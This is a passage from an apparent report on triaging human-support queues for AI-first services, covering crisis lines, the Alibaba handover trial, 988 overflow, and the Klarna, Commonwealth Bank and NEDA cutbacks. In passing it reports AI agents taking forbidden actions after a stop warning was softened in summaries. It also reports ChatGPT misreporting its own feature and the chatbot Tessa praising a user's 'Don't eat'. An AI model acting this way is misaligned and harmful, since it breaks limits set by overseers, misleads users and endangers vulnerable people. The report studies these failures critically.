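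- The follow-up post says that the service was positioned to answer 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes.
- The founder, Nancy Lublin, said in Mack Institute's *This Nonprofit Is Using AI to Power 24/7 Counseling* that high-risk texters had waited less than two minutes with the word list and less than 38 seconds with machine learning.

These times are believable, but they are weak evidence that the model chose the right people. The priority formula predicts a short wait for any small group that goes first, whoever is in it. If the running example moved 7 randomly chosen people per hour to the front of the queue, they would also wait about 43 seconds. Extra staff also helped in December 2017, when hundreds of volunteers logged in to respond.

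Crisis Text Line doesn't appear to have published the figures that would settle the matter: how long everyone else waited during these surges, how many of them left, and how long high-risk texters waited when the model missed them. If the 94% covers only people the model flagged, and it flagged 86% of those at high risk, then the share of all high-risk texters answered within five minutes could be as low as 81%. There is also no published comparison of what happened to texters before and after the change. *Response From Crisis Text Line*, a 2025 letter by Trujillo, the chief executive, gives five examples of the organisation's recent research, none of which evaluated the triage.

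Crisis Text Line still sorts its queue. Its *Privacy Policy*, dated April 2026, says it may use automated processes to decide which texters reach a counsellor first, based on urgency. An article in the first issue of *Interconnected* says that AI moves messages suggesting suicidal thoughts or self-harm to the top of the queue. Neither explains what kind of model now does this, or whether it reads beyond the opening messages, as the organisation's follow-up post said it hoped to do. People still hold all the conversations, and Crisis Text Line's *Code of Conduct* bans volunteers from using outside AI tools to draft replies. The sorting matters more now, because volunteers handled more than 1.5 million conversations in 2025, according to Crisis Text Line (2026).

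### ReachOut's four levels

ReachOut, an Australian youth mental health service, published a much fuller evaluation of a similar idea. It runs a forum where young people support one another and trained moderators step in when needed. *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* (Milne, McCabe and Calvo, 2019) describes software that gave every new post one of four labels. Green posts could be left to the community, amber posts needed a moderator if nobody else replied, red posts needed a prompt reply, and crisis posts suggested that someone was at risk of harm. Moderators saw the unanswered amber, red and crisis posts in a to-do list beside the forum.

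The researchers compared the four years before the launch in August 2016 with the eleven months after moderators had received training. They also ran the software on the old posts so that both periods had the same labels.

| Label | Median time to a moderator's reply, before | After | Share of posts with a reply, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 2 h 23 min | 29 min | 81% | 82% |
| Red | 2 h 10 min | 26 min | 76% | 80% |
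| Amber | 2 h 9 min | 30 min | 65% | 60% |
| Green | 38 min | 33 min | 34% | 44% |

Before the change, moderators already replied to a larger share of the serious posts, but they took nearly four times as long to answer a crisis post as a green one. They tended to answer green posts quickly or not at all. The software affected how soon moderators replied much more than whether they replied. The drop in replies to amber posts was deliberate, since moderators were trained to leave those posts alone if the community had responded.

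Not all of the improvement came from sorting. New volunteers joined at about the time of the training, and the number of moderators online was the strongest predictor of a fast reply. But the largest falls in reply times came in the first four months, before the new volunteers arrived. The evidence is weakest for crisis posts, because there were only 37 in those months. The paper's abstract reports that triage made no significant contribution to how quickly they were answered, while its results section reports a small one.

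ReachOut's system differs from a live queue because a post stays on the page, whereas a caller can hang up. Milne and colleagues didn't measure whether faster replies helped the young people. They worried more about missed posts than false alarms, since moderators who trust a to-do list may stop looking elsewhere, so they tuned the software to err toward flagging posts and let ordinary members add posts to the list. An AI-first service could give responders and people in the queue a similar button to report that a case is more urgent than its label.

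### Protecting people at the back

Strict priority can leave people with routine needs waiting for as long as more urgent cases keep arriving. Khokhar and colleagues point out that a hospital patient may then get help only after becoming critically ill, when treatment may take longer. Several rules reduce this risk.

**Priority can rise with time waited.** *High-Priority Expected Waiting Times in the Delayed Accumulating Priority Queue* (Bilodeau and Stanford, 2020) analyses queues in which people earn credit as they wait, and those in more urgent classes earn it faster. Each free responder takes the person with the most credit. This rule becomes first come, first served if all classes earn credit at the same rate, and strict priority if the less urgent class earns none.

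Suppose urgent people always go first, and everyone else is ranked by points, with serious people earning five a minute and routine people earning one. A serious person then overtakes a routine person who has waited 40 minutes only after waiting eight minutes themselves. When demand is 15% above normal, this rule raises the average serious wait from 1 minute to 4.9 and cuts the average routine wait from 21.7 minutes to 20.6. The average routine gain is small because it is spread over so many people, but the rule does more for those who would otherwise wait longest. Extending it to urgent people would be a mistake, since it would delay them for a similarly small gain.

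In a variant, people with routine requests start to earn credit only after a set delay. Bilodeau and Stanford found that for some common types of target, no delay was always better.

**A share of openings for routine cases.** In Khokhar and colleagues' model, when urgent and routine cases are both waiting, a free responder takes a routine one with a fixed probability. If that probability were one in ten, an urgent person at the head of the line would wait about 56 seconds instead of 50 when all responders are busy. Unlike a separate routine team, this keeps all responders working from one queue.

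A reserved share changes little in a moderate surge, because routine people already get most of the openings. It matters when urgent and serious people alone exceed capacity, as they would at 4.5 times normal demand. The share would then give routine people about 7 openings an hour for 189 arrivals. Most of them would be better off with an appointment for the next day. The reserved openings are more useful for people whose detector labels are least certain, since they are most likely to be in the wrong class.

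**Scoring people again while they wait.** Neither of these rules helps a mislabelled urgent person much, and they would still wait about 20 minutes. In an AI-first service, the AI can keep talking to people in the queue, score them again as they send new messages, and move them to the front as soon as those messages show that they are urgent. If the detector misses 20% of urgent people at first but finds half of those within five minutes, the average urgent wait at 1,150 conversations an hour falls from 4.8 minutes to a little over 3.

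In Khokhar and colleagues' model, people whose condition worsens while they wait join the back of the more urgent line. A support service should instead count the time they have already waited and place them ahead of newer arrivals in the same class. It should also let scores move people down, but only after a human has checked, because someone in danger may turn to a safer subject or stop replying.

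### People who learn which words work

If certain words move people up the queue, some will learn to use them. Lublin named several in her interview, and said the service was four times as likely to have to call the emergency services when a texter used a crying-face emoji as when they used the word "suicide". There is no published evidence that texters took advantage of this. Most people who contact a crisis line have little reason to, though customers who want a refund have more.

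If half of the routine people in the running example falsely claimed to be in danger, with demand 15% above normal, the formula gives a wait of 68 seconds instead of 43 for people truly in danger and about 3 minutes for serious people. The honest half of the routine class would wait 41 minutes, almost twice as long as before. That would tempt the honest half to exaggerate as well, and if everyone did so, the service would be back to answering people in order of arrival.

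A crisis line should accept that some people will exaggerate, and should not ask anyone to prove that they are in danger. A general service can let responders do a short check and return anyone who exaggerated to their original place in the queue, which removes most of the reward for exaggerating. It can also make sure that angry or threatening language never changes the order within the routine class, so that customers don't learn to use it to be answered sooner.

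Quebec's suicide prevention platform directly asks people at risk whether they plan to attempt suicide in the coming minutes or hours, according to *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform*. Those who say yes join the queue at once with a priority rating, and others complete a short questionnaire about their suicidal thoughts. The question works even for people whose writing a detector would misread, but anyone can lie in reply, and it fails people who are unwilling to admit a plan. A service should therefore use both the question and a detector, and act on whichever indicates more danger.

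### Errors that differ by language and dialect

A detector may miss more of the people who write differently from those whose messages it was trained on. Crisis Text Line built its own model because most ready-made tools had been trained on formal language, which texters rarely use. Its follow-up post left open how to adapt the model to other languages and to words specific to a culture. The service now also works in Spanish, but it doesn't appear to have published error rates for each language. Writing also differs by age, and Common Sense Media's *A new partnership with Crisis Text Line to develop AI safety standards* warns that young people often express distress indirectly, in language that keeps changing.

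This evidence gives good reason to expect unequal errors, but it doesn't show how large they are. In the running example, at 1,150 conversations an hour, suppose the detector labelled 5% of urgent people in one group as routine and 30% in another. Urgent people in the first group would wait 1.8 minutes on average, and those in the second 7 minutes. Both would wait less than if everyone were answered in order of arrival, but sorting would have created a gap between them. If the detector couldn't process a group's language at all, urgent people in that group would wait longer than with no sorting, because they would all be placed in the routine class.

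A service can put everyone who uses a particular language or dialect in the serious class by default until it has tested its detector in that language or dialect. If that moved 5% of people in the routine class up, the serious wait would rise by about 3 seconds and the routine wait by about a minute. Each language then needs its own check of conversations that the detector labelled routine, because an overall miss rate of 5% can hide a much higher rate among a few hundred people who use one language.

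## Handing over, and helping people while they wait

Sorting the queue protects people with urgent needs, but most others still wait, and the responder who answers them has to take over a conversation the AI began. A poor handover wastes the responder's time, and a badly managed wait can lead people to leave before anyone answers. The best evidence on handovers comes from an experiment at Alibaba.

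### The Alibaba experiment

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* describes an August 2024 trial on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. The trial covered 647 customer service workers, who work remotely, earn a fee for each chat and handle about three chats at once. For the first two weeks, they all worked as usual. From August 15 to 31, 302 of them, chosen at random, supervised an AI that answered standard requests. They handled all other chats themselves. The other 345 workers continued without the AI.

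Only 5.8% of the 680,676 chats were simple enough for the AI. Two programs monitored each AI chat. One looked for requests beyond the AI's abilities (a technical escalation), and the other for customers who were frustrated or doubted the service (an emotional escalation). The supervising worker took over when either program raised an alarm, and could also step in earlier.

The table shows how chats in the AI group differed from those without the AI. Customers rated chats from 1 to 5, and "came back" means they got in touch again about the same problem within seven days.

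| Chats | Number | Duration | Average rating | Share who came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chats | 680,676 | 3% shorter | No clear change | No clear change |
| Chats the AI could take | 39,432 | 15% shorter | 0.41 lower | No clear change |
| Chats only humans could take | 641,244 | 2% shorter | 0.09 higher | No clear change |
| AI chats with a technical escalation | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
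| AI chats with an emotional escalation | 954 | 50% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points higher |
| AI chats a worker took over unprompted | 1,362 | 10% longer | 0.52 lower | 3 points lower, perhaps by chance |
| AI chats with no escalation | 3,874 | 48% shorter | 0.86 lower | No clear change |

The results in the first three rows are based on random assignment. For the other four, the researchers paired each AI chat with a similar one that a worker without the AI had handled. Some durations differ from those in the paper's text, which treats its logarithmic coefficients as percentages.

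Technical escalations took longer because of the handover, but customers were as satisfied as if a human had helped them throughout. Emotional escalations were worst on every measure, but they were few. When each effect is weighted by the number of chats, about two-thirds of the fall in ratings came from chats in which no human took over. Those customers came back no more often than others, so the AI seems to have solved their problems in a way they disliked.

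In an hour-by-hour repeat of the analysis, the share of customers who came back was 2.5 percentage points higher for chats the AI could take, a statistically significant increase. The original analysis had shown no clear change.

### Why late handovers failed

Emotional escalations tended to come late in the chat, and customers' mood had worsened before a human replied. The paper's averages imply that customers had about seven exchanges with the AI before an emotional escalation, compared with about three before a technical one.

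Workers also put less effort into these chats. After taking over, they sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation. They took the initiative, for example by explaining or following up unasked, in 44% of the chats, compared with about 57% in the other two groups, but they showed just as much empathy. The researchers suggest that workers thought they couldn't win these customers back and so tried less. Pay may also have mattered, because Alibaba multiplied workers' pay for ordinary chats by a quality bonus but apparently paid for AI-eligible chats by number alone, so workers earned nothing extra for calming an angry customer.

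The comparison probably exaggerates the harm from late takeovers. The researchers matched chats on information available at the start, including the tone of the customer's first message. But a chat counts as an emotional escalation only if the customer later became upset, while many of the matched chats stayed calm. Some of the upset customers would have become upset with a human too. Workers also chose which chats to take over early, and may have chosen ones they could rescue. Early takeover probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

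This makes it harder to hold routine cases back when the queue is long. A second attempt by the AI takes no staff time, but if it fails, the responder gets an angrier customer. One option is to let people join the human queue at the first sign of frustration while the AI keeps trying. If the AI solves the problem, they leave the queue. Otherwise, they have already waited part of their time.

### What the other chats gained

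Supervising the AI also improved the chats workers handled entirely themselves. Workers with the AI switched away from these chats slightly less often and spent about six seconds less per chat attending to other customers. Ratings rose by 0.09 points.

That gain is small, but it applied to 94% of chats and offset the larger loss on the AI's chats. If both effects stayed the same size, the AI would lower the average rating once it took more than about 18% of chats. In an AI-first service, the AI takes far more than that, so the service can't count on this gain to make up for customers' dislike of the AI.

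Workers didn't save much effort on escalated chats either. After a handover they still exchanged more than five rounds of messages with the customer, compared with about seven in the average chat. A planner who assumes that the AI has already done half the work would schedule too few responders.

### What a 2024 system can show

Alibaba built the AI in May 2024. It followed scripted procedures and passed 44% of its chats to workers because it could not handle the request. Current models can handle far more, so that share is a poor guide to how often a service launching today would escalate. Newer models may also write in a way that customers like better, which would narrow the ratings gap in chats with no escalation.

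The findings about people should hold for longer. A better AI will still fail sometimes, and the person who takes over will still meet a customer who has explained the problem several times. The experiment may understate the damage in a surge, because every AI chat on Taobao already had a worker assigned, so nobody had to queue after an escalation. In an AI-first service with a long queue, an upset customer also has to wait.

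### What the handover must carry

*Agentic Metacognition* (2025), a proposed design for AI agents that notice their own failures, lists what a human needs when taking over: the whole conversation, the person's first request, any partial results, the state of the task when the AI stopped, and the reason for the handover. A support service should add any signs of risk in the person's own words, any deadline, and a safe way to reach them if the conversation drops.

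Commercial products already pass on some of this information. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot Studio sends the human the conversation history, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. The paper finds no step in these examples that checks whether the human understood what they received.

Summaries can also weaken a warning without leaving it out. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents working in sequence. One agent correctly spotted a reason to stop, such as a missing approval. Another wrote the handover, and a third acted on it without seeing the original records. When the warning went through unchanged, the third agent always obeyed it. After several rounds of summarising, the warning had lost its force in 97% of handovers, and the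 third agent took the forbidden action in 32% of cases. When the notes left the problem for someone else to settle later, the agent took the forbidden action in 61% of cases.

Adding an explicit stop label cut the rate of forbidden actions from 81% to zero. Naming the missing approval without the label left the rate at 73%.

A human responder can scroll up and read the conversation, which the third agent could not do. But someone with 20 people waiting may read only the summary. "The user discussed feeling hopeless" accurately describes a person who said they would not be alive tomorrow, but it sounds much less urgent. Sun and colleagues kept four things in a complete warning: the instruction to stop, the unresolved condition, the person responsible and a safe alternative. A service can build its handover note around the same four, in fixed fields above any summary.

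| Field | Example for an urgent case |
|---|---|
| The person's own words | "I don't think I'll be here tomorrow" (9:04 p.m.) |
| What the responder must not do | Close the chat or refer the person elsewhere before asking about immediate danger |
| What nobody knows yet | Whether the person is alone, and where they are |
| What the AI tried | Gave the crisis line's number, but the person did not want to call |
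| Who is responsible until the responder replies | The shift supervisor |
| What to do if the chat drops | Text the number the person gave, and do not leave a voicemail |

The software should copy the person's words directly from the conversation into the handover, so that no model can soften them. If someone asked only for a refund, the handover needs just the request, the order number and what the AI tried.

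Good notes also shorten the queue. In the running example, a note that saved two minutes of repeated questions would cut the average conversation from 20 minutes to 18 and raise the team's capacity from 72 people an hour to 80. The mean wait would fall from 1.5 minutes to about 25 seconds at normal demand, and from 15.5 minutes to about 2 minutes when demand is 15% higher.

### Who is responsible until a human replies

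On Taobao, the supervising worker was responsible for each AI chat from its first message. In a queue, there is a gap between the AI deciding to escalate and a responder starting. If the AI writes that it is transferring the person and then stops replying, nobody is looking after them.

The telephone equivalent of a good handover is a warm transfer, in which the first person stays on the line until the second picks up. A University of Chicago report on 988 also calls this an attended transfer. The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Minimum Standards for Crisis Contact Centers* (2025) require centres to be able to make warm transfers and to accept them from outside organisations. An AI-first service could therefore agree a transfer route with a crisis centre in advance.

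In chat, the AI should keep replying until the responder sends a first message, not just until they open the chat, because a busy responder may open four chats at once. A named supervisor should be responsible for everyone in line and should get an alert when an urgent person has waited too long. The service should also measure the wait up to the first human reply.

The responder's first message should say that a person has joined and repeat the most important thing from the note, such as "You told the assistant that you might not be here tomorrow." This shows the person seeking help that someone has read their words and lets them correct any mistake, a check on understanding that the commercial products lack.

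### The AI as company

While people wait, the AI can update their risk scores, talk to them and collect documents. There seems to be no published trial of an AI that keeps people company in a crisis queue, so the evidence for it is indirect.

Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI chatbots for emotional support. Most were already receiving clinical care. The most common reason participants gave for turning to AI was not wanting to burden other people. Many kinds of participants reported benefits, but those who had thought about suicide in the past year described more reliance on the AI and more replies that could have contributed to harm. The more serious people's condition was, the less they wanted the AI to escalate a crisis.

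The survey respondents had sought out chatbots on their own, so people queuing for a human may feel differently. Still, the survey suggests that the people who most need a responder may be the most willing to settle for the AI. A message about high demand could make this worse, because someone who already feels like a burden may take it to mean that others need help more.

An AI that is too comforting can do harm. Someone may feel a little better, leave the queue and be in danger again an hour later. On a health line, a person may spend 20 minutes describing chest pain to the AI when they should have called an ambulance.

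The AI should work towards the human conversation, not replace it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) classifies replies by whether their main thrust is to move the person towards help elsewhere or to continue the chat. A reply that mentions a helpline in passing and then invites the person to say more counts as continuing the chat. A service could grade its AI's replies to waiting people in the same way. The AI should also ask every few minutes whether anything has changed, and show the emergency number throughout. Participants in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey ranked honesty above warmth, which is a good reason for the AI to say plainly that it is a machine and that a person is coming.

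### Telling people how long they will wait

People tolerate a wait better when they can plan around it. At a refund desk, an honest estimate of the wait also leads some of them to stay with the AI, as it did in Kagan and colleagues' experiments.

The estimated wait has to account for the people who go first. In the running example, a team working at full capacity finishes a conversation every 50 seconds, or 72 an hour. In a surge of 1.5 times normal demand, 27 urgent and serious people arrive each hour and go first, which leaves 45 openings an hour for routine cases, or one every 80 seconds. Someone 30th in the routine line would then wait 40 minutes, rather than the 25 minutes calculated from the team's full rate. An estimate that ignores priorities will be wrong for almost everyone in the routine line, and people who are still waiting after 25 minutes are likely to hang up.

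On a crisis line, the wait estimate should be a time rather than the number of people ahead, for the same reason that the AI shouldn't talk about high demand. Anyone who can't safely wait that long needs another way to get help immediately.

### Calling people back

A callback lets someone keep their place in line without staying on the phone, so they can do something else during a 45-minute wait. It also moves some of the work into quieter hours. It doesn't reduce the total work and may add to it, because people who would have given up now get an answer, and responders spend time on calls that nobody picks up.

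The US Social Security Administration (SSA) offers a callback to anyone whose expected wait is longer than five minutes. According to SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general, 23.8 million callers received a callback in the year to September 2025, while 9.3 million held until an employee answered.

| | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
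|---|---|---|---|
| Published average time to answer | 13 min | 30 min | 7 min |
| Average wait for people who stayed on hold | 51 min | 1 h 40 min | 19 min |
| Average wait for a callback | 1 h 49 min | 2 h 32 min | 1 h 2 min |

The published figure is so low because the agency counts everyone who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. If the September mix of callers was like the whole year's, people waited about 50 minutes on average to speak to an employee, not 7. The audit found the published figure accurate by the agency's own definition, and waits fell over the year. But the 5.6-minute average the agency announced for the following year probably leaves out callback waits too. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) reports that the agency had stopped publishing callback waits that summer.

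The agency gave people no estimate of when the callback would come, and it cancelled any callback that employees hadn't made by the end of the day. That would seriously fail a benefits applicant whose deadline is the next morning. A service should give a time window, move unfinished callbacks to the front of the next day's line, and count the wait from the first request.

Callbacks are usually wrong for urgent cases. The person may not pick up, and a call can put them at risk. Healthbeat's *When suicidal calls come in, who answers?* describes a Georgia woman who used to call the state crisis line from behind her car so her boyfriend wouldn't hear. A callback 45 minutes later might have reached her indoors, where he could hear it.

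988 crisis centres must offer two follow-up conversations to anyone who has had suicidal thoughts in the past 24 hours, starting one to three days later. A service could similarly call people who left the queue after the detector flagged them, if they had agreed to be called and given a safe number.

### Alerting someone the person trusts

Friends and relatives can also help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, launched in May, that can alert a friend or relative. An adult user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the case and decides whether to send the alert. The alert says only that self-harm came up in a worrying way, and includes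 no part of the chat.

The first difficulty is getting people to set it up. In September, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported that ChatGPT didn't mention the feature when a colleague of the reporter opened a new account. When the colleague asked about it, ChatGPT suggested she was thinking of another app. The feature didn't work in voice conversations. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers.

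Experts saw some value in the idea. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, said that people in her focus groups wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, doubted that a chatbot's nudge would persuade people who had never told anyone. Her reason was that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, which matches what Varadarajan and colleagues found.

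The second difficulty is that the reviewers have their own queue. OpenAI aims to review each case in under an hour, while the urgent target in the running example is two minutes. If 1% of the 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning had a trusted contact, and each triggered one review, the team would get about 71 cases an hour, nearly all that the 24 responders in the example can handle. A surge in distress would lengthen this queue too.

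A support service could use a simpler version that needs no reviewer. The AI could ask whether there is someone the person would like with them while they wait, and help them write the message. The person would decide whom to tell, which matters if the obvious contact is someone they are afraid of. The offer should never move anyone down the queue.

The table applies these options to the running example.

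| Class | During the wait | If nobody answers within the target |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | The AI stays, asks about immediate danger and offers to help contact someone the person trusts | After 2 minutes, send the person to a backup team and alert the supervisor |
| Serious | The AI gives an expected wait, gathers documents and asks whether symptoms have changed | After 10 minutes, offer a callback the same day and before any deadline |
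| Routine | The AI gives an expected wait and keeps trying to solve the problem | After 15 minutes, offer an appointment within one business day |

### Overflow on the 988 lifeline

The largest working example of a backup team is the 988 lifeline, which generally reroutes unanswered calls to national centres after two minutes, and texts and chats after five. It gives local counsellors this time to answer because they can offer more help. GAO reports that they know the local mental health services and can connect people to mobile crisis teams, while backup counsellors have limited information about services near the caller.

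Overflow works well for calls. Local centres answered about 83% of them in September 2025, and the average time to reach a backup counsellor, including the time before rerouting, never exceeded about two and a half minutes in any month. For texts, the backup had become the main service, receiving about 65,600 of the nearly 120,000 sent that September, because 12 states had no local text service and many others couldn't keep up.

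A backup that handles so much ordinary demand has little room for a surge. In its worst months, it answered only 74% of texts and 57% of chats, and people waited more than 21 minutes on average for a reply to a text. People who overflow to the backup join a second queue, which may be as long as the first.

Sorting the queue by urgency first makes overflow much easier to manage. In the running example, when demand is 15% above normal and urgent people go first, about 9% of them wait longer than two minutes. The backup team would receive roughly two urgent people every three hours. If people were answered in order of arrival, the team would receive nearly five an hour. 988 centres can't use this approach, because the 988 Lifeline standards forbid them to sort contacts by risk to manage capacity. The standards also ban automated attendants on incoming calls, so a centre probably couldn't have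 a voice AI answer callers before its counsellors do either.

The national backup centres worked only in English, so the Spanish service had no backup. People who chose Spanish waited, with no time limit, until somebody answered or they gave up. Spanish calls were therefore answered less often. GAO found that their answer rate rose from 63% in July 2022 to 84% in September 2025, still below the 90% for the lifeline as a whole. About 1,500 Spanish calls went unanswered that month. As the number of chats grew fivefold in just over two years, their answer rate fell from 99% to 76%.

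Small specialist teams are the most likely to need a backup, because random bunching of calls affects them most, and the least likely to have one. Local 988 centres can bring in interpreters for more than 240 languages. After a two-minute wait, 988 could send Spanish calls to a local counsellor with an interpreter. This would be slower and clumsier than talking to a Spanish-speaking counsellor, but better than having no limit on the wait. An AI-first service could use AI translation the same way, as long as it had tested the translation on conversations about danger.

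Each reroute is another handover. The backup team should receive the existing note so that people don't have to start again. The note should be left unchanged, because Sun and colleagues found that warnings weaken most when information is summarised several times in a row.

### Georgia in 2025

Georgia's crisis lines had to rely more on overflow when their staff shrank. The state pays Carelon Behavioral Health, part of the insurer Elevance Health, $17 million a year to run 988 and an older state crisis line. According to Healthbeat, performance fell sharply after Carelon dropped the subcontractor that managed staffing. Counsellors in Georgia had been answering more than 80% of the state's 988 calls, but that share fell to 73% in March 2025 and 62% in April. It recovered to 72% by October and 79% by December.

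A fall like this can happen without a jump in demand. In the running example, losing 5 of the 24 responders would cut capacity to 57 people an hour, below the 60 an hour who arrive on a normal day. The queue would then grow without limit unless people left it or went elsewhere.

Many callers did go elsewhere. Carelon pointed out that national backup centres took the calls that Georgia missed, which probably prevented a much worse outcome. But those counsellors were unlikely to know Georgia's services, and every Georgia call they took left them less time for other states. Overflow can cover a bad evening, but recovery took at least nine months, and a shortage that long needs more staff.

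Georgia's mental health commissioner wrote to Carelon that callers were abandoning 18% of calls, when the state required 3% or less. The state then narrowed its definition of an abandoned call to count only people who disconnect after more than 30 seconds on hold. The new definition also leaves out calls rerouted to backup centres, even if the caller hangs up before anyone there answers. The abandonment rate fell as a result, but the change didn't get anyone an answer sooner. To avoid missing these people, a service should follow each person from the first request for a human to the first human reply, whichever team answers, and count everyone who never gets one.

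## What happens when the human backstop is removed

Georgia ran short of counsellors after its contractor dropped the company that managed staffing. Other services have cut their human responders on purpose, often expecting AI to take over the work. A service's human backstop consists of the responders who remain available when the AI fails or should not act alone.

### The case for removing people

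Removing the human backstop can be reasonable when people already wait too long for a reply, because a decent automated answer that night may help someone more than a good human answer a week later. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, ran a helpline for more than 20 years, and contacts more than doubled after the pandemic began. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* reports that by 2023 the helpline couldn't respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and that replies to messages could take 6 to 11 days.

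The other main argument for removing the human backstop is cost. Walker (2026), in *The Curious Psychology of Queues*, says without giving a source that AI can answer customers for a tenth of what a human costs. AI also works through the night and keeps no one waiting in a surge. Models keep improving, so a chatbot's mistakes in 2023 are weak evidence of how a current model would perform.

The argument for removing human responders depends on the AI handling the cases they used to handle. No service appears to have removed all its responders and then published evidence that the people it served fared as well as before. Most success stories come from services that kept their staff. Octopus Energy, a British supplier, raised customer satisfaction from 65% to 85% with AI-drafted emails, but employees reviewed the drafts. The US Social Security Administration reported much shorter waits after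 staffing cuts, but its published average counts a callback as zero wait.

### Klarna, where costs fell and then rose

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, provides the best evidence that a service can cut human support and maintain quality. It launched an AI assistant built with OpenAI in early 2024. Fortune (2024) reported the company's claims that the assistant handled two-thirds of customer service chats and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also said that conversations took two minutes on average, compared with 11 before, and that repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

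Klarna's headcount fell from about 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half*, mostly because the company stopped replacing people who left. Those figures cover all employees. Klarna also pays outside firms for thousands of customer service workers, and it doesn't seem to have published how many of those it cut.

AI probably explains less of the saving than the company's publicity suggested. Fintech Takes points out that spending on customer service and operations fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023, before the assistant launched, and to $203 million in 2024. Those are drops of 16% and 15%, so costs fell no faster with the assistant than without it.

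Costs then rose to $53 million in the third quarter of 2025, from $44 million a year earlier, according to Klarna's accounts. But the number of active customers grew by 32%, so the cost per customer fell by about 9%, a far smaller gain than the company advertised.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality". He promised customers would always be able to reach a human. News stories described this as a return to hiring, but Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, found that the hiring began as a pilot with two freelance agents. The company still wasn't replacing most employees who left, and CX Dive reported that the AI was still handling two-thirds of inquiries, the same share as at launch.

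Klarna never published a measure showing the drop in quality. It said satisfaction hadn't fallen after the launch, and later that customers rated the AI on a par with human agents. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna had lost staff who knew the business well.

Both accounts could be true. If satisfaction dropped by 10 points among the third of customers who needed a person and held steady among the rest, the overall average would fall by only about 3 points. A service that cuts staff should therefore report satisfaction and repeat contacts separately for difficult cases.

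Klarna always had humans behind the AI. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant in 2024, found that it quoted the company's documents and quickly passed Orosz to human support. Klarna's experience is therefore evidence about having a smaller backstop, but only weak evidence about having none. According to Fortune (2026), Siemiatkowski still expects the workforce to fall from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, as about 20% of employees leave each year.

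### Commonwealth Bank, where the arithmetic didn't support the cuts

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia tried to replace 45 customer service jobs with a voice bot. *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (Campbell, 2025) reports that the bank had planned to cut 90 roles in all, including these 45, and that it said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

That is a small reduction for a bank this size. Tarre (2026), in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*, puts the contact centre's volume at about 50,000 calls a day, or 350,000 a week, so the reduction was about 0.6% of calls. The 45 roles were about 1.9% of the bank's 2,400 contact centre staff. Taking the bank's claim at face value, the bot had saved enough work for about 14 roles. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different dates and the bot may have answered only some kinds of call. Still, growth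 of less than 1% in calls would have cancelled out the saving.

Calls grew, according to the staff. The Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, a notice to members, describes managers offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank wouldn't share its call figures. The union says managers admitted that they hadn't properly considered that the increase would last for months. The bank was vaguer, telling Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant.

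The bank apologised and let the 45 people keep their jobs, move to another role or leave with a payment. It published no waiting times, so we don't know whether customers noticed anything. The bank measured how many calls the bot took but gave too little attention to how many were still coming in.

The bank restored the jobs but still expanded its use of AI. A year later it had a much larger system, built with Microsoft, that handled more than two million conversations a month. By the bank's count, about 84.6% of its self-service messaging conversations in May 2026 ended with the problem resolved in the messaging channel, but Tarre doesn't report how many of those customers later phoned about the same problem. When a customer's language suggests that they are vulnerable, the system passes them to a specialist, along with the context and an automatic summary.

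### NEDA, where the helpline and the chatbot both disappeared

NEDA went further than either company. Nearly 70,000 people used its helpline in 2022. Five or six paid staff and two supervisors ran it with 90 to 165 volunteers at a time, many of whom had recovered from eating disorders. On March 31, 2023, NEDA told the staff that it would close the helpline and turn to a chatbot called Tessa around June 1.

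Besides the backlog, NEDA's managers attributed the closure to a rise in contacts from people who were suicidal or reporting abuse, whom volunteers had no crisis training to help. They also said that new reporting duties had raised the organisation's insurance costs. Staff linked the closure to their union, which had won certification four days before the announcement. In Tech Workers Coalition's *Chatbots Can’t Care Like We Do* (2023), helpline workers accused NEDA of breaking labour law and ignoring their concerns about working conditions. NEDA denied that the closure had anything to do with the union.

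Some evidence supported using Tessa, though for a narrower job. Researchers had designed it to use prewritten replies to lead people through a course on body image. In a small study, college students who used it became less worried about their weight and shape than a comparison group, and the difference remained six months later. Another study by the same team found that it missed warning signs. When Tessa asked one user to set a small healthy eating goal, the user replied "Don't eat", and the chatbot congratulated them.

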